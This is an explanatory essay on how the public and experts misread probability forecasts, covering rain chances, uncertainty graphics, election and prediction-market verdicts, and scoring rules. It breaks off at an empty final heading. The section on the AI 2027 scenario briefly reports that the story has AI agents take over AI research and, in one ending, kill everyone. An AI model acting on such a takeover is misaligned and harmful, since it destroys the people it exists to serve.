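By the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop probabilities from forecasts because they thought the public misunderstood them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39 per cent chose the correct meaning of a 30 per cent forecast, while 56 per cent thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The two chances can be very different. If a storm is sure to bring rain to three of a town's ten districts, but nobody knows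 which, each resident has a 30 per cent chance of rain at home even though rain somewhere in the town is certain.

Dropping the number would not have helped, since only 28 per cent identified the event correctly when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today". The same people had little trouble understanding the probabilities themselves, and 72 per cent knew that forecasters use them to describe uncertainty. Seven of the 78 who answered that question chose the answer that forecasters use probabilities so that their forecasts "will never be completely wrong".

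Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether a 30 per cent chance of rain meant rain in 30 per cent of the region, for 30 per cent of the time, or on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct answer, days like tomorrow, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in all four of those cities was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

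In January 2017 interviewers asked a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany a similar question. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, report that 23 per cent answered correctly and 47 per cent thought it would rain in 30 per cent of the area. Even among 144 specialists at the German weather service, 21 per cent chose that interpretation.

The area and time readings both turn possible rain into certain rain. The area reading may be tempting because if every place has a 30 per cent chance of rain, the share of the area that gets wet will average 30 per cent over many such days. On a single day, however, the share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Readers who expect rain in 30 per cent of the area will think the forecast failed whenever the whole region stays dry.

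Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasters for not saying what a 30 per cent chance of rain is a percentage of. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters. Official explanations of rain forecasts have sometimes added to the confusion. In 2002 the Dutch weather service explained on its website that a 30 to 70 per cent chance of rain meant both "possible" and "in some places". Experience seems to help little, since people who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning.

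Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often people misread forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues asked people to explain a 30 per cent forecast in their own words, 82 per cent of those who answered either repeated the probability or described it as a frequency, and hardly anyone wrote something false. Misreading a forecast may also have little effect on behaviour. In the five-city survey, people who took the percentage to refer to days said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56 per cent, on average, compared with 54 per cent for those who took it to refer to time and 51 per cent for those who took it to refer to the region.

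### Uncertainty drawn as a quantity

Psychologists call it a deterministic construal error when people read a display of uncertainty as one definite outcome or quantity. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) reviews the evidence for this error, including experiments in which Savelli and Joslyn came across it by accident.

In one study, participants saw a forecast of the day's high and the night's low, with a bracket around each temperature. A prominent key explained that the bracket marked the range that would contain the actual temperature with 80 per cent probability. Even so, 36 per cent of participants took the top of the daytime bracket as the day's high and the bottom of the night-time bracket as the night's low. With a forecast high of 41 degrees Fahrenheit and a bracket from 37 to 45, for example, they would have expected a high of 45.

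Savelli and Joslyn then tried to prevent the error by changing the design of the picture. They replaced solid lines with broken ones, blurred the ends of the range, put the key inside the forecast and drew a separate line joining the day's high to the night's low. They also replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure, so that readers had to do arithmetic to make the mistake. People still made it. The error almost disappeared only when the researchers replaced the picture with text giving the same information, which 94 per cent read correctly.

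The misreading led to worse decisions about when to issue heat and freeze warnings. But people who saw the bracket decided as well overall as people who read the text, so the misreading did little practical harm in this experiment.

American hurricane maps often show a "cone of uncertainty", which covers the paths the storm might take and widens because forecasts are less certain further ahead. Many people, including some emergency managers, have thought the cone shows the size of the storm and that the storm will grow. Drawing a set of possible paths instead makes this error less common but introduces another, because people expect more damage if one of the lines happens to cross their location.

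Experts also misread coloured maps. In a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues, a third of the professional weather forecasters thought a deeper colour meant more rain, when it meant a greater chance of more than a hundredth of an inch. In another study, almost half of the expert users, who worked in fields such as agriculture and emergency management, took a grey area on a climate outlook to mean "normal temperatures", although it showed only the probability of near-normal temperatures.

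*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* suggests that people make this error because one outcome is easier to think about than several, and because they have often seen the same colours and shapes used for definite quantities. Most experiments can't detect the error, since researchers tell participants at the start that the picture shows uncertainty. Readers of a newspaper or a weather app aren't told this, so the error may be more common among them.

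### A chance of winning mistaken for a share of the vote

Election forecasts can cause a similar confusion because a candidate's chance of winning and expected vote share are both percentages. A small lead in votes can produce a large chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested experimentally how 4,151 Americans handle the two numbers.

Participants read about an imaginary Senate race in which they agreed with candidate A. Some saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning and some saw both. The researchers varied the expected share from 45 to 55 per cent and matched these shares to chances of winning from 13 to 87 per cent. The table gives the average answers when A was furthest ahead.

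| What participants saw | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Across all the races, they were also seven points more certain of the winner on a 100-point scale. Some had mixed up the numbers. Among participants who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 per cent gave that figure, to within one point, as the share of the vote. Only 0.6 per cent of those who saw the vote share gave the matching figure.

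However, the extra certainty was partly justified. By the researchers' figures, A had an 87 per cent chance of winning. Participants who saw that number underestimated it by 17 points, while those who saw the vote share underestimated it by 27. The probability forecast therefore gave people a more accurate idea of A's chance of winning, though it misled them more about the margin.

The two versions of the forecast didn't quite match either. With an expected vote share of 55 per cent, an 87 per cent chance of winning implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, or a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 9. Half of the people who saw the vote share without the chance of winning were also shown a margin of plus or minus 2, which describes how precisely the polls' average is known. Taken at face value, that margin would have made A's victory almost certain. But showing it had no effect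 on people's answers, which suggests that most of them couldn't work out the chance of winning from a lead and a margin of error.

Westwood and colleagues also tested turnout in a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, players belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their own. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's supposed share of the vote and its chance of winning. Turnout fell as that chance moved away from 50 per cent, by 3.4 percentage points at 70 per cent and by 6.9 points at 90 per cent.

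The projected vote share had no detectable effect on turnout, but the shares varied only between 40 and 60 per cent, which made an effect harder to detect. The estimated effect per percentage point was almost as large as that of the chance of winning, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Players could understand the forecast and still stay at home. A vote was worth $1 only to a player with at least a 25 per cent chance of deciding the result, so a player interested only in money should hardly ever have voted. Removing players who misremembered the numbers didn't change the finding.

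Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a Clinton victory may have helped Donald Trump in 2016 by keeping some Democrats at home. They point out that Clinton lost Michigan by only 0.2 per cent, and that Americans who expect one candidate to win "by quite a bit" are about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote. This could have happened, but their evidence doesn't show that it did. Real voters may go to the polls out of duty or to vote in other races, and people who expect an easy win may differ from others in ways that also affect turnout.

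### Calling the most likely value "likely"

When there are many possible outcomes, the most likely one can still be improbable. The most common electoral-vote total in Nate Silver's 2024 simulations came up only 6 per cent of the time. In official guides, "likely" means a much higher probability, 55 to 80 per cent for American intelligence agencies and 60 to 90 per cent for NATO.

In six studies with 2,228 people, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022, *What is a “likely” amount?*) found that ordinary speakers don't follow these guides. In one study, 187 participants saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a Norwegian road. Some said whether particular costs were "likely" or "not likely", and the others estimated the probabilities.

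| Cost of the road | Probability on the chart | People who called it "likely" | Average probability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £90–120 million | 42% | 95% | 57% |
| £100–110 million | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| Above £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

A cost of £100–110 million was slightly less probable than a cost above £130 million, but three times as many people called the lower cost "likely". They seem to have used "likely" for values near the middle of the chart, whatever their probability.

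This is a reasonable way to talk, since "likely" can mean "more likely than the alternatives". The probability estimates are harder to defend. People gave almost the same probability to the range of £100–110 million as to the wider range of £90–120 million, which contains it. That leaves almost no probability for costs of £90–100 million and £110–120 million, which had a combined chance of about 27 per cent on the chart.

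In another study, participants judged three ranges of sea-level rise that together covered every possible outcome. They gave these ranges average probabilities of 49, 50 and 46 per cent, which add up to about 144 per cent. Printing the percentages above the bars of the cost chart didn't solve the problem. Of 43 people who chose only the middle bar as the "likely" cost, ten gave its printed probability of about 16 per cent, and most of the others gave more than 50 per cent.

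Poor chart-reading doesn't explain these answers. In the last of the six studies, the 65 per cent of participants who answered three questions about the chart correctly used "likely" in the same way as everybody else. The exaggeration doesn't depend on that word either. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, let people predict in their own words how long a battery would last or how much a pair of jeans would shrink. Most predicted the most common value, and they still overestimated its probability.

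### Treating a probable step as certain

People may accept that an event is only probable and then forget this when they work out what follows from it. Psychologists call this belief digitization, because people round the probability to 0 or 1.

In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) told about 100 people that a foreign government had a 70 per cent chance of raising public spending and a 30 per cent chance of cutting it. They also said whether American shares were likely or unlikely to rise in each case. Participants then predicted how much the stock market would change over three months.

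| If spending rises (70% chance), shares are | If spending falls (30% chance), shares are | Average predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| unlikely to rise | unlikely to rise | +0.33% |
| likely to rise | unlikely to rise | +3.57% |
| unlikely to rise | likely to rise | +0.37% |

Good news that depended on the 70 per cent event added 3.24 percentage points to the prediction. Good news that depended on the 30 per cent event should have added three-sevenths as much, or about 1.4 points. It added 0.04, so participants made their predictions as if the 30 per cent chance they had read about were zero.

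One objection is that participants may have thought the question asked for the most likely change rather than the average one. Ignoring the less probable event would then be sensible, because the most likely change depends mostly on the more probable one. Johnson and Hill reply that every participant would have had to read the question that way to produce these results. An earlier experiment answers the objection better because it asked for the probability that the market would rise, which depends on both events. Participants there gave the more probable event an 83 per cent chance on average, so the other event should have raised their answers from 29 to about 38 per cent, but they answered 30.

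This rounding does more harm in a long argument. Suppose a prediction depends on three steps, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A reader who treats each step as settled will think the conclusion is certain, though it is more likely to be false than true.

### Why narrow ranges seem more trustworthy

A wide range is always at least as likely to contain the outcome as a narrower range inside it. For example, warming of 2 to 6 degrees is at least as probable as warming of 3 to 4 degrees. Yet people often trust the narrower forecast more.

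*Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (Løhre and Teigen, 2017) reports five experiments on how people judge the probability of wide and narrow ranges. Some participants reasoned correctly that a wide range is more probable because it covers more possibilities. Others thought it less probable because they associated it with an uncertain forecaster. The correct reasoning was somewhat more common when people could compare wide and narrow ranges directly. The association with uncertainty was slightly more common when they saw only one kind of range. Readers usually see a single range, which encourages the mistake. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six further experiments, in which people perceived wide climate forecasts as less certain, although such forecasts are more likely to be right.

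People have good reason to dislike very wide ranges. In 1995 the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which widening an estimate makes it more likely to be true but less useful. "The road will cost between nothing and £200 million" is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone planning a budget. A narrow range can be the better forecast even when it misses. If the road costs £125 million, a 90 per cent interval of £90–120 million has an interval score of 130, compared with 200 for one from nothing to £200 million, and lower scores are better.

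It is sensible to prefer a narrow range because it is more useful, but its narrowness doesn't make it more likely to be right. A forecaster with better information can give a narrower range without missing more often, so precision can be a sign of knowledge. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that listeners may take a precise number as a cue to expertise unless they think the precision is unwarranted. But any forecaster can narrow a range by accepting more misses, so only a record of past forecasts can show whether the precision is justified.

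People's preferences between narrow and wide ranges change once they know the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked people to judge forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions after learning what had happened. Participants considered a range accurate if the outcome fell inside it or on its edge, and paid little attention to how far the outcome was from the most likely value. A narrow range can thus make a forecaster look more expert beforehand but less accurate afterwards than a wide one would.

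### What a different presentation changes

Replacing numbers with words makes a forecast less clear. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 per cent, while their readings of "possible" clustered around 5 and 55 per cent. The same person can also use a word in one sense and understand it in another. Juanchich and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked at a range of forecasts and said that a sea-level rise of 45 centimetres was "possible", though only 10 per cent of the forecasts showed it. The same participants later put the chance of this rise at 50 per cent.

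Stating a probability as a frequency can make it clearer if the forecaster specifies what is being counted. When the psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac began telling patients that three to five of every ten people who took it had sexual problems, the patients seemed less anxious. An election forecaster could say that a candidate would win 850 of 1,000 repeated elections. Westwood and colleagues say this wording is easier to understand than an 85 per cent chance, but they did not test it.

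In a test, showing people the chance of winning and the vote share together reduced the proportion who gave the chance of winning as the vote share from 8.6 to 2.1 per cent. But people who saw both numbers still expected a more decisive victory than those who saw only the vote share.

Another approach is to show readers several simulated outcomes so that they can see the variation. One version is an animation that shows possible outcomes in quick succession, and people have detected trends more easily from these animations than from ordinary error bars. Still pictures of many outcomes have worked less well. An experiment on shipping routes through ice compared a plain statement, such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick", with three kinds of chart, one of which drew a separate line for each possible outcome. Participants made similar decisions with all four formats, but the chart with many lines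 led them to overestimate the uncertainty.

Charts can help when people must act quickly. In an experiment on wildfire evacuation, coloured danger maps led to better decisions than text when time was short, but made little difference when participants had time to think. No format has been best for every task, and people don't always understand the charts they like. In a study of climate charts, how easy people found each chart was largely unrelated to how well they answered questions about it.

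### Fan charts

A fan chart shows the central forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands, which usually widen further into the future. Each band has a stated chance of containing the outcome. The Bank of England made the format well known with its inflation forecasts. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it stop using fan charts, though he stressed that it should keep communicating uncertainty.

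In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues have since tested the charts by showing imaginary inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. They used six formats: a single line, a fan chart, a range, a box-and-whisker plot, a set of speedometer-like dials, and a dot plot. The dot plot, like one the Federal Reserve publishes, showed the separate forecasts of several experts.

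The public found the single line easiest to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7, with the fan chart second at 4.1. But the single line gives no information about uncertainty, and half of the public thought this meant there was little. The other half said they couldn't tell how uncertain the forecast was. Many people also misread the dot plot, taking agreement among the experts to mean that the outcome was fairly certain. About 80 per cent of the public could find the most likely value in every format, so the uncertainty bands didn't hide the central forecast. Overall, the fan chart best conveyed both the central forecast and the uncertainty.

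In a second experiment, 1,600 people saw a central bank's inflation forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, then learned how far inflation had differed from it, and then saw a new forecast. The single line brought people's expectations slightly closer to the bank's at first. After people learned of the error, their expectations moved away from the bank's inflation target, but less so among those who had seen the fan chart. Participants generally thought inflation was easier to predict than it is, and the fan charts made their estimates of the uncertainty more realistic. Charts with a 90 per cent band did this better than charts with a 70 per cent band.

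These findings support Bernanke's view that a central bank should communicate uncertainty, but they count against replacing fan charts with a central forecast alone. They don't show whether a bank should replace the charts with alternative scenarios, because McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios. The participants were also paid to study the forecasts, unlike most households.

### Decisions with and without the probability

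People also misread single-value forecasts, so the errors described above are not by themselves a reason to withhold probabilities. Susan Joslyn points out in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a forecast high of 53 degrees is only the middle of a range that might run from 49 to 56. Readers given only the single number have to guess the range.

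Readers often guess a forecast's uncertainty badly. Fleischhut and colleagues asked their German sample how many of ten local summer thunderstorm forecasts, made a day ahead, would turn out to be false alarms. The typical answer was four, but the true figure was about eight. Even the weather service's specialists typically said five. People can also overestimate uncertainty. In Savelli and Joslyn's temperature experiments, those who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw the 80 per cent range.

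The people who saw that range also made better decisions about freeze warnings, although other research suggests that most people can't explain such a range correctly. They could see whether it included the freezing point without understanding the statistics. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports several other experiments in which numerical probabilities led to better decisions and more trust than single-value forecasts. The benefits were the same for people with a high school education or less as for college graduates.

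Many of these experiments come from Joslyn's laboratory, but other researchers have found similar results. In a 2001 study in Zimbabwe, farmers with little or no formal training in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel whose sections represented the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved with practice. In a 2018 experiment on catching buses, people who saw the probabilities of different arrival times made better decisions about when to get to the stop than people who saw a single predicted time.

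When the danger is severe, showing people probabilities may help only if the probabilities are fairly high. In two experiments with tornado warnings, people were more likely to protect themselves when they saw a map of probabilities than when they saw a conventional warning, but only where the chance of a tornado was above 50 or 60 per cent. At lower probabilities the maps made little difference, although a 40 per cent chance of a tornado is ample reason to take shelter.

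## How forecasts are declared right or wrong afterwards

Once an event is over, journalists and readers often mark a probability forecast right or wrong, usually by treating a probability above 50 per cent as "yes" and one below 50 per cent as "no". The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). Under this rule, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is wrong whenever the day stays dry, even though three in ten such days should be dry.

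### What the 50 per cent rule misses

Suppose three forecasters each give the same probability to all of ten events, and eight of the events happen.

| Probability given every time | Right by the 50 per cent rule | Average Brier score | Average log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 8 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

All three forecasters get the same mark under the rule, although the one who said 80 per cent was calibrated and had the best Brier and log scores. The rule also gives forecasters no reason to report what they believe, because someone who thinks an event is 80 per cent likely can say 51 or 100 per cent and expect the same mark.

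Judging forecasts by whether they fall on the correct side of 50 per cent can still show, over many questions, that a group does better than guessing. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasters' estimates in a tournament were on the correct side on 75 per cent of days, compared with 47 per cent for chance.

Whether a model is judged right or wrong about a single election can depend on which day's forecast is checked. Bill Scher recalls in Washington Monthly that Nate Silver's model gave John McCain a 52.1 per cent chance of winning in mid-August 2008 and Barack Obama 96.3 per cent on the day before the vote. Judged by whether its favourite won, the model was wrong in August and right in November. But the August forecast gave Obama an almost even chance, so his win was hardly evidence against it.

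### A forecast of 50.015 per cent

In Silver's final forecast for the 2024 election, Kamala Harris won 50.015 per cent of 80,000 simulations, The Independent reported. By the usual rule this was a prediction that Harris would win, and it was wrong. But 50.015 per cent is 40,012 simulations, only 12 more than half. If Silver had run the same model again with new random numbers, the count would typically have changed by about 140, which could easily have changed which candidate he "predicted".

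Salon noted that Silver had run twice as many simulations as usual. In one place it printed Harris's share as 50.15 per cent instead of 50.015, which made her lead over an even split ten times too large. It also gave a "final predicted electoral college count" of 271 for Harris and 267 for Donald Trump, presumably an average over the simulations. The most common result in that forecast was a Trump victory with 312 electoral votes. Commentators could therefore read the same forecast as predicting a narrow Harris win or a clear Trump win, depending on which number they chose.

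An even forecast implies that anyone who is very sure of the winner is overconfident, so it makes a claim even though it doesn't name a winner. Silver, however, told an interviewer in Nevins's *Got election anxiety* that with a forecast so close to 50/50, "it's kind of like no one's really saying anything".

Headlines often present a probability forecast as a prediction of one winner. After the Democratic convention in 2024, Silver's model gave Trump a 52.4 per cent chance and Harris 47.3. Blaze Media's *Nate Silver's latest election forecast spells doom for Kamala Harris* reported this as a disaster for her. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes another model, which gave Harris a 25 per cent chance 100 days before the vote. That model deserves more credit for Trump's victory than an even forecast does, but only by a factor of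 1.5, because it gave him a 75 per cent chance instead of 50.

### Verdicts on 2016 and 2020

Scher writes that no probability model predicted Trump's victory in 2016. The statistician Rafael Irizarry reached the opposite verdict the day after the election, arguing in *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) that "Statistically speaking, Nate Silver, once again, got it right". Both were describing a forecast that gave Trump a little under a 30 per cent chance of winning. Scher judged it by which candidate it favoured, and Irizarry by how it treated uncertainty.

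Irizarry compared the results in 16 competitive states with the ranges that Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, had published. One result fell outside its range, which Irizarry called exactly what we should expect from 95 per cent intervals. According to an update to the post, they were 80 per cent intervals, so about three misses would have been normal. One miss is fewer than expected, but not alarming. If the states were independent, the chance of one miss or none would be 14 per cent, and shared polling errors make such a result more likely.

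Irizarry also wrote that a forecaster who gives the favourite a 70 per cent chance in each of ten elections should be wrong three times. That is correct on average, but a calibrated forecaster would miss exactly three only about 27 per cent of the time. The better argument for FiveThirtyEight is that most of its rivals had given Trump a much lower chance.

In 2020 critics condemned a forecast of the US presidential election before they knew the result. FiveThirtyEight had given Joe Biden an 89 per cent chance of winning, the share of its simulations in which he won. The morning after the vote, when Biden led Donald Trump by 238 electoral votes to 213, the International Business Times reported that Nate Silver, the site's founder, "may have missed again". It quoted a tweet claiming that he had run 40,000 simulations and been "wrong in 90% of them". Biden was later declared the winner.

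The complaint would have been mistaken even if Trump had won. The 40,000 simulations together formed one forecast, which gave Trump about a 10 per cent chance, but the critic treated them as separate predictions. Silver praised his 2024 forecast for predicting the map exactly, yet by the critic's method it was wrong in 94 per cent of its simulations, because only 6 per cent gave Trump exactly 312 electoral votes.

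### The failed favourites of 2026

Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, the Wall Street Journal listed recent failures by prediction markets. According to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), which quotes the article, the list included elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin in which candidates "polled as high as 90%" and lost, although these figures were market prices, not poll results.

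We can't tell from a list of favourites who lost whether the markets' prices were wrong unless we also know how many favourites there were. If the prices are right, one in ten candidates priced at 90 per cent should lose. The table assumes that the elections are independent.

| Number of favourites at 90% | Upsets we should expect | Chance of at least three upsets if the prices are right |
|---|---|---|
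| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 7% |
| 30 | 3 | 59% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% |

Suppose a market gives each favourite a 90 per cent chance of winning. Three upsets among three favourites would be very strong evidence that the prices were too high. Three upsets would be normal among 30 favourites, but among 100 they would suggest that the prices were too low, because a true chance of 90 per cent would produce three or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who looks only for upsets will find three in each case. When the favourites have different prices, the expected number of upsets is the sum of the chances the market gave to their opponents.

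On the morning of Brazil's presidential run-off in October 2026, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro an 81 per cent chance, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won with 51.8 per cent of the vote. Landymore (2026), in *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*, conceded that one upset doesn't make the markets worthless, any more than one dry day discredits a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain. His better objection was that the polls, which offered a rival forecast, had shown a close race. A forecaster who had called the race even would have given Lula a 50 per cent chance, about 2.6 times the probability that Polymarket did.

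According to *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发，预测市场80%胜率翻车*, a Chinese financial news report by Zhang, one poll published on the eve of the vote had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, and another had found an exact tie three days before the vote. If the uncertainty in the final margin had a standard deviation of 5 points, an 80 per cent chance of winning would require an expected lead of about 4 points. Traders must therefore have thought that the polls understated Bolsonaro's lead by 3 or 4 points, or that the race was much more predictable than a 5-point standard deviation implies. Many observers in Brazil expected his family to do better than its polls.

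Zhang reports other reasons for doubt that existed before the vote. Bolsonaro's price rose from about 64 to 80 per cent between the two rounds, while less than $32 million changed hands on Polymarket. Brazil had blocked access to Polymarket and Kalshi in April, so few of the traders were local. These facts are stronger evidence against the price than the result alone. The title of the Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) is still right, because an event with roughly a 20 per cent chance can happen without the forecast having been wrong.

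### "Who got the election right?"

Before the American midterms, the press described them as a test of prediction markets. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026) quotes Politico as writing that the vote would show whether the markets' "predictive chops hold up". The verdicts on the markets came within hours of the polls closing.

Reuters' *Democrat Andrews' South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) called a Senate race the markets' "first high-profile miss" of the night. Kalshi and Polymarket had given the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70 per cent chance, but the Democrat, Annie Andrews, beat her. Candidates given a 70 per cent chance should lose three races in ten, so Graham's loss was not unusual.

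The market price may even have been a good forecast. No Democrat had won a Senate seat in South Carolina for 28 years, and Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. A forecaster who relied on that history might have given Andrews, the eventual winner, a 5 per cent chance, one-sixth of what the markets gave. The 50 per cent rule would still count both forecasts as equally wrong.

Later that day, Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported a more favourable verdict from an unnamed source, who said that Polymarket's election forecasts had been about 98 per cent accurate. Most American elections are so one-sided that a high figure is easy to reach. If 395 of the 435 House races are safe, somebody who gets all of those right and tosses a coin for the other 40 will be right about 95 per cent of the time. Reaching 98 per cent would mean picking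 about 31 of the 40 close races correctly, which shows some skill but is much less impressive than the overall figure suggests.

Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, judged that the markets had largely beaten late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. A poll estimates vote shares and a market price gives a chance of winning, but this comparison reduces each to a predicted winner, which discards most of the information in both. It also leaves out the statistical forecasts made from polls, which the New York Times found to be as good as the markets for most of the campaign.

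*As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (Laidlaw, 2026) went further and claimed that the markets had known "from the start". According to Reuters, traders on Kalshi in April gave a "blue tsunami" a 55 per cent chance, which left a 45 per cent chance that it wouldn't come.

### How a scenario became a prediction of 2027

Readers can shorten a forecast of a date in the same way. In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the development of AI. In the story, AI agents take over coding and AI research by 2027 and rapidly create more capable successors. In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

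In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific hypothesis is worth working out even if it is unlikely. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication, further modelling had moved his median to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode. None of the authors then had a median of 2027. They noted Kokotajlo's change in a footnote but kept the story's dates, because a rewrite would have taken a long time and hardly changed the story's implications.

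Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 24 per cent to 2027, 18 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029 and 36 per cent to later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2028, so the predicted year depends on which one is reported. The forecaster also thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that 2027 is not the year, so the headline "Expert predicts 2027" would misrepresent the forecast.

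In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, including The Guardian in *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the authors had originally thought this "would likely occur by 2027".

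In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains of "substantial errors" in this coverage. Some reports compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median, which exaggerates the change. If the forecaster in the example moved the median from 2028 to 2030, this comparison would make a two-year delay look like three years. Several reports also attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's estimates. The project had disclosed this on the website, but has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

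The newspapers were right about the direction. Kokotajlo himself wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. He and his co-authors are also partly to blame for the confusion, because they chose the title and admit they did not report their old medians or new mode prominently.

In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the authors compare the story's pace with real events and estimate that progress has been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the story predicted. At that rate, an event the story set at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication, would happen between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. This is a better test than waiting to see whether the whole story comes true in 2027, because it uses many dated claims and measures how far off they were.

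### Credibility after an unlikely event

People's verdicts also depend on how the forecaster expressed the probability. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark showed people a forecast that an event was "unlikely", had a 20 per cent chance, or had a 10 to 30 per cent chance. After learning that the event had happened, participants rated forecasters who had used numbers as more credible than those who had used the word. The ratings had not differed significantly before participants learned the outcome.

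Robert Collins and David Mandel extended these experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it about a 20 or a 70 per cent chance. Participants read that they had invested after a high forecast or stayed out after a low one, and then learned what the stock did. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment with 601 people used 25 and 75 per cent. The table shows which kind of adviser participants found more credible, and by how many standard deviations in each experiment.

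| Forecast of a large rise | Stock rose | Stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("unlikely", or 20–25%) | Number (0.96 and 0.80) | Word (0.80 and 0.46) |
| High ("likely", or 70–75%) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel think that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20 per cent chance" leaves the choice more open. An adviser who gives a number therefore gets less blame when the unlikely event happens and less credit when it doesn't. In the second experiment, participants took "unlikely" to mean a 48 per cent chance on average, which rules out another possible explanation, that they took the word to mean a much smaller chance than 25 per cent.

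Participants seem to have judged the adviser mainly by whether the advice implied by the forecast had paid off. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome was almost unrelated to how credible participants found the adviser. The design encouraged this, since every participant read about acting on the forecast and becoming richer or poorer. Each participant also saw only one forecast, so nobody could check the adviser's calibration.

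In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc gave participants repeated forecasts and had them play the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding whether to pay for salt before a possible freeze. Participants who saw numerical uncertainty as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew more reluctant to act on them than people who also saw the uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty beforehand can therefore preserve some trust after a miss. That trust was useful in this task because even the less accurate forecasts contained information.

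### "It was only a probability"

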